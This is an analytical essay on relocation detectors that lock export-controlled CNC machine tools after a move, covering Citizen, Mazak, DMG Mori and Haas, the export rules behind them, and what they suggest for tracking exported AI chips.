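# Machine tools that lock when moved, and what they suggest about self-monitoring AI chips

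## Machine tools, export controls and goods that move after sale

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal and other hard materials. Lathes, milling machines and grinders are the common kinds. Most modern ones use computer numerical control (CNC), in which a computer steers the cutting. The most precise machines can make weapon parts as well as car parts, so governments license their export. Since the 2000s, several makers have also fitted machines with a relocation detector, which senses movement and stops the machine from running until the maker unlocks it. US lawmakers and the chip company Nvidia are now looking for ways to track exported AI chips, and machine-tool makers have well over a decade of experience with customers whose equipment locks when moved.

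### One machine, two kinds of work

A CNC machine moves a cutting tool and a piece of metal relative to each other along several axes. Three are straight lines (left and right, forward and back, up and down). A five-axis machine adds two axes of rotation, and its controller can move all five at once, so the tool can follow a curved surface from almost any angle. According to Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009), in *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, factories pay for this because on a machine with fewer axes the operator has to stop and reposition the part, or carry it to another machine, and each of those steps takes time and can introduce error. Their study was for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Most of the civilian uses in it are predictable, such as aircraft parts, engines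 and medical items, but licence applications also mentioned moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle.

The military uses overlap heavily with the civilian ones. Watts and colleagues, drawing on a Pentagon list of critical technologies, name quiet submarine propellers, turbine blades, small gyroscope parts and nuclear weapon components. *War Machine* (2024), a study of Russia's arms industry by the US research group C4ADS, adds precision-guided munitions.

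Positioning accuracy matters here as much as the number of axes. It is how far an axis can stray from the position that the program commands, and on the best machines the error is a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). This accuracy matters to weapons programmes because, for example, a gas centrifuge for enriching uranium spins a thin-walled cylinder at very high speed, and small errors of shape throw the cylinder off balance. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses the country's exports, uses the same example in *安全保障貿易管理の最近の動向* (2025), a slide deck on recent changes to its controls. A machine tool that a customer buys to make cars could end up making centrifuges, because the two uses differ only in the program that the operator loads and in who runs the factory. Officials call such goods "dual-use".

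### How list controls work

Supplier countries coordinate their controls through four groups, which METI distinguishes from the weapons treaties they support. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1978, the Australia Group (chemical and biological goods) from 1985, the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987 and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) from 1996. Members agree on lists of goods, then each government writes the lists into its own law and issues its own licences.

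The 2019 edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), sets precise limits. A milling machine is controlled if its positioning error along any straight axis is smaller than 6 micrometres, if it has two or more rotary axes for contouring, or if it can coordinate five or more axes at once. Any one of these is enough, so even a fairly coarse five-axis mill is controlled, apart from some very large ones. For grinders the accuracy limit is 4 micrometres. Lathes are judged only on accuracy, with a limit of 6 micrometres for machines that can turn parts more than 35 millimetres across. Special-purpose machines that can make only gears, crankshafts or cutting tools are exempt. Instead of testing every machine it sells, a maker can measure five machines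 of a model and declare the average, but a model that falls just outside the limits must be reconfirmed every eighteen months.

National rules can follow these entries almost word for word. For example, the same list covers mandrels, the forms over which a factory shapes metal, if they can produce cylindrical rotors with an inside diameter between 75 and 400 millimetres. A Japanese ministerial order, in English on the government site Japanese Law Translation, gives the same limits. Exporting a listed item from Japan requires a METI licence for every destination, even when the customer is the exporter's own factory abroad. "Catch-all" rules also require a licence for unlisted goods when the buyer or the intended use looks suspicious.

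Officials look at the customer as well as the machine. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, an exporting government should obtain a statement from the end user of what the goods are for and where they will be, and an assurance that they will not be used for nuclear explosives. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the exporting government should also require its own consent before any later transfer to a third country.

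### After delivery

Nearly all of this checking happens before the machine ships. Officials assess a particular buyer at a particular address, and they seldom refuse. According to Watts and colleagues, BIS processed 217 applications to export five-axis mills, grinders and similar machines between 2001 and 2007. It approved 184, returned 30 without a decision and denied three. These figures leave out exporters who didn't apply because the process was slow. Because refusals are so rare, the controls depend a good deal on whether buyers later do what they said they would.

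A machine tool can change hands or move long after it is first exported. METI's rules for used machine tools set a cutoff at twenty years from manufacture, which suggests how long these machines stay in trade. Over that time the owner may sell the machine, merge with another firm, or move the machine to a new plant across the border. If the owner goes bankrupt, a liquidator sells the equipment to whoever pays. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list covers second-hand goods, but the original exporter has no part in those later deals and may never hear of them. By then the machine may also be in a country that enforces its export rules loosely.

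METI now treats this as a problem with the method. In April 2024 an advisory panel told the ministry to consider the risk of military use that develops over time, not only the risk at the time of the transaction. That October, officials warned in METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2024) that looking only at listed items "might limit our imagination". They suggested closer checks on end users, instructions to overseas subsidiaries, and relocation detectors, for which METI has since eased some licensing.

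### What the buyer of a Japanese machine signs

The older answer to the problem is a signed promise, or assurance. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) set out the usual wordings in June 2024 in *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution*, a guide for foreign owners that covers three documents.

| Document | Promise about use | What the owner must do before a move or sale |
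|---|---|---|
| Statement of Assurance | No weapons of mass destruction | Get the supplier's agreement before sending the machine to another country |
| Letter of Assurance | Civil use only | Get the supplier's written consent before any resale, relocation or export |
| End-Use Certificate | Civil use only, by the named user in the named country | Get the exporter's consent before export; bind any new owner to the same promises |

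The Letter of Assurance is the strictest about movement. JMTBA's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a reference sheet that accompanies the guide, explains "re-transfer" as a move to another location, so an owner who moves a machine to a second plant in the same town has to ask first. Under the Statement of Assurance, the same owner could move the machine or sell it to a neighbour without asking.

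METI's own form, the *End-Use Certificate (EUC)*, deals most fully with resale. In it, the buyer promises to pass the machine only to someone who does civil business and accepts the same commitments as binding. METI's *Notice relating to the End-Use Certificate (EUC)* adds that the owner needs the exporter's written consent before transferring ownership or the right to use the machine, and must send documents showing that the new user exists and what it does. The new user then signs a certificate too. METI may also ask, at any later date, who holds the machine and how they are using it.

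JMTBA gives two different answers on how long the commitments last. According to its sheet for users, they last until the owner sells the machine to a third party or scraps it. JMTBA's *For local subsidiaries and local trading companies* (2024), written for dealers, says they last until the end user "uses up or scraps" the machine, and does not mention a sale. The difference matters less under the End-Use Certificate, because the next owner signs a new form. Under the other two documents, it is hard to tell who, if anyone, is still bound after an approved sale.

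JMTBA asks owners to contact the supplier, or failing that the manufacturer, even when they have little choice, as in bankruptcy, merger, scrapping, a government order to move the machine, or evacuation from a disaster. It lists no exemption for any of these cases. Local dealers must wait for the Japanese exporter's decision before anyone moves a machine. JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) also tells dealers what to check when they visit a customer's factory on other business: whether the machine is still there, whether anyone has altered it, whether it has a new owner, and whether another firm in the building does military work.

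The penalties listed in the association's sheets are commercial. An owner who breaks a promise may find that METI blocks its next purchase of a Japanese machine, and may lose service on other machines it has used properly. METI may also ask the Japanese exporter to stop dealing with the local firm that handled the sale. These penalties are a serious threat to a manufacturer that depends on Japanese equipment and plans to stay in business. They probably do little to deter a front company that wants one machine and never intended to keep its promise, and they cannot affect a firm that no longer exists.

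JMTBA shows two warning plates used on some machines. One has a request that the owner follow the export laws and tell the maker about any resale or export. The other, for machines with a relocation detector, has a warning that the system will prevent operation if someone relocates the machine or if "a vibration beyond regulation" reaches it. Owners should call the service office before any move after the first installation. A second-hand buyer who signed nothing can still read a plate on the machine, which is an advantage over a letter in a filing cabinet. The wording about vibration means that a machine could in principle lock without having been moved.

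### AI accelerators and the four functions

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is built for the calculations that train and run AI models, which are largely simple arithmetic done in parallel on a huge scale. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes how the rules define the restricted chips by performance thresholds. The machine-tool entries use micrometres and axes in much the same way. In 2025 Japan added advanced parallel-computing chips to the national control list that covers machine tools. As with machine tools, the controls are weak after delivery. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald 2026) points out that once chips leave the exporter's hands, a buyer can resell them or build them into a larger cluster. Many reach their users through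 server builders, distributors and scattered resellers. Under US rules, neither Nvidia nor the server builder is responsible for what a reseller does unless it had "knowledge" of a planned diversion, a standard that does not excuse wilful blindness. Smugglers have exploited a gap that Ansari criticises in the controls, which depend on an ability to check on chips after the sale but do nothing to provide it.

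Proposals to fix this with technology, for machine tools or for chips, combine four functions:

- **Detecting** a move: the device senses that the equipment has moved, or lets someone work it out.
- **Disabling** the equipment, so that it no longer does its job.
- **Reporting** to someone, such as the maker or a government, where the equipment is or what state it is in.
- **Releasing** it again, for example with an unlock code or a new licence key.

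A device may detect a move, disable the machine, report the move or release the lock without doing all four. The relocation detector in METI's 2024 slides consists of an accelerometer, a rotation sensor and a circuit with a password. If the owner moves the machine without notice, it will not run until the owner gets the password from the original seller. METI mentions no means of reporting the move. Without one, the seller learns of it only when the owner gets in touch, and if a thief takes the machine and never does, it stays locked but the seller is not alerted. Watts and colleagues describe makers who used the internet connections of CNC machines to see what their customers were cutting. These connections reported on the machines without locking them, and Watts and colleagues warned that they could also expose sensitive designs to outsiders.

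Chip proposals vary in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a check that detects and reports a chip's location, estimated from how long its replies take to reach trusted servers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports a US bill on such checks, says the software could not switch a chip off. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "operating licences", under which a chip stops working unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing its key. This disables and releases chips without sensing movement, so a chip that had never left its rack would also stop if the renewal failed to arrive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would combine location reports with periodic authorisation, so that a chip could make itself inoperable after an unauthorised move.

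Whether a moved device disables itself or only reports the move affects honest owners as well as smugglers. Reporting doesn't interrupt a legitimate user's work, but it achieves nothing unless somebody acts on the report. If the device disables itself, the owner's production depends on how quickly the holder of the unlock code responds.

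## The first makers to lock moved machines: Citizen and Mazak

Two Japanese makers, Citizen Machinery and Yamazaki Mazak, chose to disable machines that had been moved. During 2007, each began fitting a relocation detector to every new machine it built, including those for customers in Japan, although no export law required it.

### Citizen's detector, 2001 to 2007

Citizen's Cincom lathes turn small, slender parts from metal bar. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom, which sells and services them in the United States, calls the lock a "Motion Relocation Detector" in a notice to customers. According to the notice, Citizen introduced the detector in Asia in 2001 and found it successful as part of its export-control system. In April 2007, Citizen made it standard on all new machines, "whether they are shipped overseas or not".

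The notice survives on a web page called *Miyano Jnc60 Repair Manual*, next to a listing for a used lathe. The page has nothing to do with Citizen's export policy, and somebody seems to have copied the dealer's text onto it. The wording is specific enough to look genuine, and the 2007 date fits with the fact that METI had already praised some unnamed machine-tool makers in March of that year for starting to fit such devices. Only the notice supports the 2001 date. It is also unclear what Citizen counted as success, and whether the detector had ever stopped a machine on its way to a forbidden buyer.

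### Mazak's announcement

Brian Papke, president of Mazak's US company, announced its detectors on 5 December 2007, at a conference at the company's headquarters in Florence, Kentucky. Installation had already begun. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007), Mazak would put the detectors on every machine it made and issue a new passcode each time a machine moved. Papke admitted that "some potential customers may be reluctant to buy our machines" but said Mazak thought it was the right thing to do.

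Mazak also presented itself as the pioneer. It said in its announcement that the technology had existed for some time, but that nobody had yet used it to prevent breaches of US and Japanese export rules. The trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design repeated this as "an industry first". If Citizen's dates are right, the claim is wrong, because Citizen's detector had the same purpose and had already been standard for eight months. Citizen had also been selling machines with it in Asia for six years.

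### From movement to unlock code

Both companies' machines need a code before they first run and again after every move. A machine that disappears between the factory and the customer is therefore useless to whoever has it unless they can also get a code.

Once the machine is installed, the detector monitors it for movement. Neither company said what kind of sensor it used. The accelerometer and rotation sensor in METI's 2024 slides are a reasonable guess, but those slides came much later and describe detectors in general. A heavy jolt can also set off some detectors, judging by the warning plate that JMTBA shows.

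The sensor has to work while the machine is unplugged, because that is how machines are moved. MaintainX's *osp300 relocation detection unit battery*, a maintenance procedure for a control apparently made by the Japanese firm Okuma, describes a detection unit that has its own batteries, with two cable connectors. The technician must keep one connected while changing the batteries. If both come off while the main breaker is off, the machine locks when the power returns, and someone has to enter a password. Without this lock, a smuggler could disconnect the batteries, move the machine and reconnect them undetected. But a technician can also trigger the lock by mistake during routine maintenance.

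When a Citizen machine locks, it sounds an alarm and shuts down, according to the dealer's notice. Mazak's announcement mentions no alarm, only that the machine will not operate without the correct code. The difference is probably small for a machine that was moved unplugged, because the operator will discover the lock at the next start-up. An immediate shutdown would matter more if something jolted the machine while it was cutting a part.

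The control panel shows the operator that the machine is locked. In October 2021 JMTBA and the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), which works with Japanese exporters on trade controls, wrote in a request to METI that a locked machine cannot cut anything. They proposed photographs of the panel display and the serial number as proof that a particular machine was unusable.

The owner then needs a code. Citizen's US dealer asked owners to contact it before the move so that it could verify the new location and check it against the export rules. It then supplied a new password free of charge. It is unclear how the dealer verified the location, but some makers now use positioning. *Customer Geolocation* (2025) describes how Haas, a US maker, does this through a phone app. At Mazak, the company supplied the code and changed it with every move, so an owner could not reuse an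 old one. *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines* describes a similar arrangement at Komatsu, another Japanese maker, which records the new owner and location against the machine's number and issues the password as one of its services to registered customers.

An owner who has the code may still be unable to use it, because some arrangements limit who can type it in. In February 2015 CISTEC's machine-tool subcommittee told METI that this limit forced makers without a local service network to send someone from Japan. Neither Citizen nor Mazak said in 2007 whether owners could enter the code themselves, but the Citizen dealer called the process "simple", which suggests that its customers could.

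### What the makers kept to themselves

Neither company appears to have published how far a machine must move, or how hard it must shake, before it locks. They also did not explain how they generate the codes, how long an owner should expect to wait for one, or what happens if a skilled technician removes the detector or replaces the whole controller. Citizen's dealer called the device "permanent" without saying what made it so. Mazak did not say what it would check before releasing a machine, or what would make it refuse.

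There is good reason to keep the threshold and the method for making codes secret. Someone who knew the threshold would know how gently to move the machine, and someone who knew the method might be able to make a code. That reason doesn't apply to waiting times or the grounds for refusal. A factory owner needs to know those before buying, and publishing them would help a smuggler very little.

Regulators did not require the companies to say more. METI's definition of the relocation detector, in a notice of November 2009, required only that a machine moved from its place of installation need authentication, such as a password, before anyone could use it again. A crude tilt switch and a sophisticated motion sensor could both meet that definition.

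### The Mitutoyo case

Papke said the purpose was to prevent resale to countries and businesses prohibited by US and Japanese law. In *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, American Machinist's editor-in-chief, Bruce Vernyi, imagined a dealer offering a legitimate manufacturer in Eastern Europe 25 percent over the price of its new machine, no questions asked, on behalf of a client in Iran. To show that the danger was real, Vernyi cited the conviction of Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of precision measuring equipment, that June. Mazak's announcement does not mention Mitutoyo.

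Mitutoyo's three-dimensional measuring machines check whether a part has exactly the right shape, which makes them useful for building centrifuges. Toki and Lieggi (2008) traced two of these machines, which went through Mitutoyo's Singapore subsidiary to Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia in 2001. An associate of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan had arranged for Scomi to make centrifuge parts for Libya. By the end of 2002 the associate had sent the machines on to Libya through Dubai. International inspectors found Mitutoyo equipment in Libya after the country gave up its weapons programme.

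The Tokyo District Court suspended the prison sentences of four former executives on 25 June 2007, so none of them went to jail. Vernyi wrote that they "received prison sentences", which is true but misleading. Malaysiakini's *M'sian nuclear deal* put the terms at two to three years, and Reuters' *Four convicted in Japan over nuclear device exprts* (2007) reported suspended terms of up to three years. According to Lieggi and Toki, in *The Mitutoyo Case*, the judge gave weight to the executives' apparent remorse and to their having already left the company.

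Mitutoyo was fined ¥45 million, close to Vernyi's figure of $350,000. For the first six months of the export ban, it could export nothing from Japan. For the next two and a half years, the ban covered only computer-controlled three-dimensional measuring machines, with exemptions for approved customers. The editorial also oversimplifies the ban as three years for "specified products".

The case is a weak argument for relocation detectors, though, because the maker itself broke the law. According to Lieggi and Toki, Mitutoyo's leaders planned the evasion after the government refused them a licence for Iran in 1993. They commissioned software that understated the machines' accuracy so that they seemed not to need a licence. Staff from Japan then installed the real software at the customer's site. The company exported an estimated 10,000 devices this way over a decade, most of them probably for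 civilian use.

A relocation detector works only if the maker is willing to withhold the code, and it seems very unlikely that Mitutoyo's management would have withheld it from a paying customer. A lock might have helped only on the last leg, from Malaysia to Libya, and only if Khan's associate had been unable to persuade anyone at Mitutoyo to unlock the machines. Vernyi's invented dealer better illustrates the device's purpose, because in that example the maker is honest but loses track of the machine after the first sale. That problem is real. In their 2021 request, JMTBA and CISTEC conceded that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of the assurances that foreign buyers sign.

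The dates also limit how much the Mitutoyo case can explain. Citizen was selling machines with detectors in Asia at least two years before inspectors found anything in Libya. It made them standard in April 2007, after the executives had pleaded guilty but before the verdict. Mazak's announcement came nearly six months after the verdict, when METI was planning to raise the maximum fine for export violations tenfold and the maximum prison term from five years to ten. A large exporter then had good reason to show that it was careful. Vernyi's explanation was that company president Tomohisa Yamazaki had pushed the policy through because "some things are more important than commerce". Both explanations may be true, and Mazak published nothing that settles the question.

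### Why lock machines sold at home?

Neither company explained why machines sold to domestic customers should have the lock too, but the main reason was probably resale. A machine that stays in the country needs no export licence, so nobody has checked its buyer against the export rules. If only exported machines had the lock, a smuggler could buy an unlocked one on the domestic second-hand market and export it. Mazak's Kentucky plant built machines both for US customers and for export, so an unlocked version for Americans would have been an obvious source for smugglers.

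A single policy is also easier to justify to customers. A buyer in Malaysia might reasonably resent a lock that a buyer in Ohio didn't have to accept. Under a single policy, a salesperson can simply say that every machine has one. Fitting the same parts to every machine may also save some trouble in the factory.

Makers may also have a commercial motive, because the lock makes second-hand owners contact them. Komatsu's registration service handles passwords, repair enquiries and quotations for spare parts, and it sells new owners a compliance report. Citizen's dealer charged nothing for the password, and there is no evidence that either Citizen or Mazak adopted detectors for this reason. Even so, a maker that hears about every resale has a list of potential customers that it wouldn't otherwise have.

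The drawback is that the maker has to pay for a detector on every machine, including the great majority that will never go anywhere suspicious. The 2015 letter to METI included a complaint from a survey of CISTEC's members that a detector made small lathes completely uncompetitive on cost. The subcommittee gave no prices, and it had a motive to overstate the problem because it was asking METI to drop a requirement for detectors on some sales in Southeast Asia. But Citizen makes small lathes and, according to its dealer, had been fitting detectors to all of them for nearly eight years. Perhaps buying detectors in quantity made them cheap enough, or perhaps Citizen's customers were less sensitive to price.

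### Did Mazak lose sales?

Papke told Vernyi's magazine that Mazak might lose some business, or at least that some buyers might think the detector hurt their machines' resale value, but that such feedback would not change the company's mind. The worry about resale makes sense, because a second-hand buyer of a locked machine depends on the maker's cooperation and will presumably pay a bit less for it. But Papke was predicting how buyers would react, when the policy was only weeks old.

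No published figures show how the detector affected Mazak's orders. Early in 2008 Mazak's head of US manufacturing was talking about raising output in Kentucky, so the company evidently did not expect orders to collapse, but its plans are little evidence of how customers would react, since they had barely heard of the detector. Later sales totals would not help much either, because the financial crisis hit demand for industrial equipment within a year of the announcement. A useful test would compare Mazak's orders with those of a similar maker without locks in the same countries and years, but nobody seems to have done this.

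Vernyi expected Mazak to benefit as other companies followed it. Several Japanese makers adopted detectors, which suggests that they didn't regard the lock as commercially ruinous. This evidence is limited, however, because METI later made detectors a condition of certain sales, and makers that needed those sales had little choice. In 2015, CISTEC's subcommittee was still complaining that Japanese companies carried a heavier burden after export than their European and American competitors, although it didn't name any lost orders.

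## How DMG Mori and Haas unlock a moved machine, and what data they see

At least one American competitor, Haas Automation of California, has since adopted a similar lock. It now fits some machines with a relocation detector that it calls a motion sensor. DMG Mori, a Japanese maker with a large German subsidiary, has fitted detectors since 2006. The Mazak detector described in American Machinist sensed that a machine had moved, but not where it had gone. DMG Mori and Haas also check a machine's location before unlocking it. DMG Mori sends an employee to the site, and Haas has the customer do the check with a phone.

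### DMG Mori's two readings

DMG Mori's *Export Control*, a page on the company's website, describes "GPS-based devices" on all machines, meant to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy. To unlock a machine, the company follows these steps:

1. Staff responsible for export control register the coordinates of the place where the machine will stand, and the name of the employee who will go there.
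2. That employee visits the site and takes a new GPS reading.
3. The employee confirms that the two sets of coordinates are identical.
4. If they match, the company can unlock the machine. If the owner has moved it without permission, it stays off.

This splits the job between two people. An engineer who took a bribe to unlock a machine at the wrong factory would have to fake the reading or find a colleague in export control willing to register the wrong site. The company would also know whom to question afterwards. DMG Mori doesn't give this as its reason for the design, but it is the main advantage over a password that one person can read out over the phone.

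"Identical" can't be literal, because ordinary GPS receivers are off by a few metres in the open and often by more under a steel roof, so two readings at the same spot rarely agree exactly. DMG Mori must allow some margin, but it hasn't published one. A margin of a hundred metres would distinguish two industrial estates but perhaps not two tenants of the same building. The visit makes up for this, because an engineer in the factory can see whose name is on the door and roughly what the place makes. The visit is probably a stronger check than the GPS reading, and it certainly costs more.

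It is also unclear whether the GPS receiver is inside the machine or the engineer brings it. A patent by Nishimura, Ono and colleagues, *Electric equipment, and restriction removal method*, describes a similar comparison. A small plug-in receiver gets the current position, and a PC fetches the planned position registered earlier on the supplier's server. The patent may have nothing to do with DMG Mori, but it shows that a company can compare two positions without building a permanent tracker into the machine.

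DMG Mori said in a statement of 8 November 2023 that owners have to tell it in advance about any move, even within their own factory. For a move of twenty metres across the shop floor, comparing GPS positions adds almost nothing, since the receiver's error may be as large as the distance moved. The detector then serves mainly to make the owner give notice, and some owners have objected to that. DMG Mori does not say whether an employee has to visit after such a small move.

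The "all machines" in the statement cannot include every DMG Mori machine now in use. The company's German subsidiary, which joined the group in 2016, did not traditionally fit detectors, so its older machines have no lock unless someone has added one. DMG Mori described extending detectors to German-built machines as the final stage of tightening export controls across the two companies. It issued the statement in response to a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, was using a machine that appeared to come from the subsidiary. DMG Mori had no record of the academy as a customer. It guessed that the subsidiary had built the machine in about 2010 or 2011 and exported it legally, and that someone had then resold it illegally.

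DMG Mori's explanation is only a guess, and it suits the company because it blames an unknown reseller. If it is right, this is the situation detectors are meant for. DMG Mori wrote that it fitted detectors in 2006 because it is extremely difficult to find out where a machine has gone after a resale. That date is another reason to doubt Mazak's December 2007 claim to have been the first.

### Haas's check by phone

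When the sensor on a Haas machine trips, the machine raises alarm 9191, "Machine Moved". Under Haas Automation's customer instructions (Revision A, published November 2025), the owner first contacts the local dealer, an independent distributor that Haas calls a Haas Factory Outlet. The dealer opens a work order and gives the owner a code for MyHaas, Haas's phone app.

In the app, the customer selects "Geolocate", enters the machine's serial number and the dealer's code, reads a notice and types in a name. The app adds the account's email address. It then asks for three photographs: the front of the building, including a company name, logo or address; the front of the machine, where the control panel is; and the plate with the serial number. The customer submits all this to Haas, which typically reviews it in one business day. The app never shows whether the check has passed. If it has, Haas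 tells the dealer, who can then give the customer the code the machine needs. If not, Haas's export compliance team asks for more information or explains what happens next.

One code arms a sensor that has already tripped. Another is a "5-day motion sensor disable code", which Haas does not explain. It most likely turns the sensor off for five days so that the owner can make a planned move without setting off the alarm. Five days is long enough for a move across town but too short for shipping a machine overseas.

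Haas also requires a location check before a dealer can install certain options on a machine already in use, but it does not say which options. One plausible reason is that an upgrade can change a machine's export status. For example, a mill that was not covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list when it left the factory could be covered if an upgrade lets it coordinate five axes at once.

The phone check is much cheaper than sending an engineer, but also easier to fake. The app account doesn't have to be linked to the machine, so anyone with the dealer's code can do the check. This is convenient if a removal contractor is the only person on site, but the name Haas receives may not be the owner's. Haas doesn't explain how the phone determines its location. Presumably the app uses the phone's ordinary location service, which people can spoof with widely available software.

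The photographs make cheating harder, because the building in the picture has to fit both the location and the supposed owner. But a cheat could photograph a serial plate anywhere, even unscrewed from the machine. A smuggler who rented a small unit and put up a sign might well satisfy a reviewer in California, whereas DMG Mori's engineer would at least notice if the machine wasn't there.

### Which Haas machines have the sensor, and why

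Haas does not appear to have published a list of the models that have the sensor. The best clue is in the February 2026 revision of its installation instructions for the UMC-400, a five-axis mill. Technicians must roughly level "machines equipped with motion sensors" before they try to arm the sensor. The wording suggests that some machines, possibly including some UMC-400s, have no sensor. Only dealers' staff can access the detailed arming instructions.

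The levelling step also suggests that the sensor measures tilt, because a tilt sensor might go off if a technician armed it before adjusting the machine's feet. This is a guess, but it fits METI's general description of relocation detectors, which includes a rotation sensor.

Haas adopted the technology while it was in trouble with the US government. In January 2025 it agreed to pay about $2.5 million to two agencies, BIS and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions. BIS's *Haas Automation to Pay Over $2.5 Million in Combined Civil Penalties* (2025) covers 41 sales of parts, worth about $29,000 in total, to Chinese and Russian organisations on a US trade blacklist. OFAC (2025) penalised Haas for supplying one machine, 13 orders of parts and seven unlock codes to Russian firms under sanctions. In Haas's favour, OFAC noted that the company was introducing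 tools to track machines and to stop owners from moving them without approval. Those tools are almost certainly the motion sensor and the phone check.

The seven codes were for a payment lock, which is separate from the lock that a move triggers. Haas customers often buy machines in instalments, and a machine shuts itself down if a payment is late. Once a customer has paid in full, they receive a "financial unlock code" of four to six characters that lets the machine run indefinitely. Haas's Russian dealer obtained these codes for machines belonging to five firms under sanctions. It got five of the codes from a web portal and two directly from Haas staff. By OFAC's dates, it obtained the last code on 22 March 2022, nineteen days after Haas had ended the dealer's contract. Although a code costs nothing to make, OFAC judged the supply of the codes "egregious" and the sales of parts "non-egregious".

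A motion sensor would not have prevented what happened in the OFAC case, where Haas and its dealer supplied customers without properly checking who owned them. Haas could already stop a machine remotely by withholding a code, but it failed to do so. The phone check does address that weakness, because codes become available only after Haas itself has approved the location. At least for this kind of lock, a dealer with access to the portal can no longer unlock a machine alone.

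The sensors also seem to have been Haas's own idea. Under OFAC's *Settlement Agreement*, Haas promised to audit its dealers, train them every year and send OFAC annual compliance reports for five years. Its commitments do not mention motion sensors. Still, Haas had an obvious reason to volunteer something while negotiating its penalty, and OFAC counted the sensors in its favour when it set the amount.

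### A bankrupt firm's lathe

To see how the two procedures differ, suppose a car-parts firm in Thailand goes bankrupt and the liquidator sells its best lathe to a workshop in Turkey. C4ADS found brokers in Turkey, China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates supplying used machines to Russian customers. Most Turkish workshops have nothing to do with this trade, but a careful machine maker would want to know more about the buyer.

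If DMG Mori built the lathe in Japan and the Thai firm signed a Letter of Assurance, a resale needs the original seller's written consent. JMTBA's sample letter allows resale only in "unavoidable circumstances". Bankruptcy presumably counts, so the liquidator should write to the original seller before agreeing to the sale.

DMG Mori then has to decide whether to approve the sale to the workshop. For a new machine, it investigates the customer through documents and visits, and a committee of the whole board decides doubtful cases. It does not say whether it vets second-hand buyers the same way. If it approves the sale, export-control staff register the coordinates of the Turkish workshop and the name of an engineer. The lathe locks during the journey. The engineer travels to the workshop, finds the lathe there, takes the second reading and unlocks it.

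If the liquidator tells nobody, the lathe arrives locked and the workshop has to call DMG Mori. The company has registered no site for the lathe, so no reading can match. It can belatedly investigate the buyer or refuse to help, and a workshop that bought in good faith may have spent a lot of money on a lathe it can't use. If the workshop is a front and has already sent the lathe on to Russia, the engineer won't find it in Turkey. If the front ships the lathe after the engineer leaves, the detector should lock it again.

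Now suppose the lathe is a Haas with a motion sensor. The liquidator can ask the Thai dealer for a five-day disable code, but the voyage takes weeks. If the code disables the sensor for only five days, as its name suggests, the sensor will be active again while the lathe is at sea, and the lathe will show alarm 9191 when the workshop switches it on. Haas handles customers through regional dealers, so the workshop has to contact the dealer for Turkey, which opens a work order. Someone at the workshop takes and submits the photographs.

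Haas now has the serial number of a lathe that it sold in Thailand and the lathe's position in Turkey. Its reviewers could easily compare the place of sale with the current position, although Haas does not say that they do. An honest workshop might get its code the next working day, far sooner than an engineer could arrive. But these steps take place at the machine, so the workshop may have to pay for the lathe and its transport before it learns whether Haas will unlock it. The Turkish buyer may also run into the payment lock, because a bankrupt firm is quite likely to have missed instalments, and a lathe that shuts down for non-payment does so anywhere.

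Both procedures check where the lathe is rather than what it makes, so they would miss a front company that kept it in Turkey and made weapon parts there. The coordinates would match and the photographs would be genuine. DMG Mori's engineer might notice something odd during the visit, but the company could wait until afterwards to start the military work.

### What each maker learns

Neither company describes its lock as a way of collecting data, but a release leaves a record.

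| | DMG Mori | Haas |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Intended coordinates before the visit; a second reading on site | Phone's position and a photograph of the building, when the customer submits the check |
| Identity | Name of the visiting employee; the customer's details from earlier investigations | Name and email address of the person using the app; serial number; any company name on the building |
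| Time of the move | Whatever the owner says when giving notice | Whatever the owner tells the dealer |
| Between checks | No collection described | No collection described |

The maker knows least about when the machine was moved. The machine's control could record when the sensor tripped, but neither company mentions collecting such a record. Without one, the maker knows only that the move happened between the last check and the owner's call. For a lathe that ran undisturbed for eight years before the bankruptcy, that could be any time in eight years. The liquidator's paperwork would probably narrow this down, if the liquidator cooperated.

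Haas collects more data about individuals because its procedure depends on a person with a phone. Haas Automation's *Website Privacy Notice*, which covers the MyHaas app, lists geolocation as data that may count as sensitive. Some privacy laws let people limit how a company uses such data. Haas does not offer that option because it says it uses the data only for purposes it considers necessary. It sets no fixed deadline for deleting the data.

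Haas may also pass the information on. Haas Automation's *Haas Customer Privacy Notice* (2021) allows the company to disclose customers' personal information at a regulator's request or under a search warrant. Both notices cover personal data. A factory's coordinates are not obviously personal, but Haas receives them through the app with somebody's name and email address. An owner should probably assume that a US export official could get a particular machine's location from Haas, at least as of the last check.

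### Do the locks report continuously?

Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014), which drew on a discussion among machinists, described a package of GPS and gyro sensors inside a Mori Seiki (DMG Mori's former name) mill that shut it down after a move. Boing Boing did not claim that the mill reported its position to the maker, though a reader could easily assume so. OFAC's phrase about tools to "track" a machine's location could lead to the same assumption.

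The makers' procedures suggest that the machines don't report their location. DMG Mori's employee has to go to the factory and take a reading, which would be odd if the machine already sent its coordinates to the company. Haas asks the customer for a photograph of the building. It would have little reason to do this if its machines reported where they were, and even less reason to rely on a phone that doesn't have to belong to the owner.

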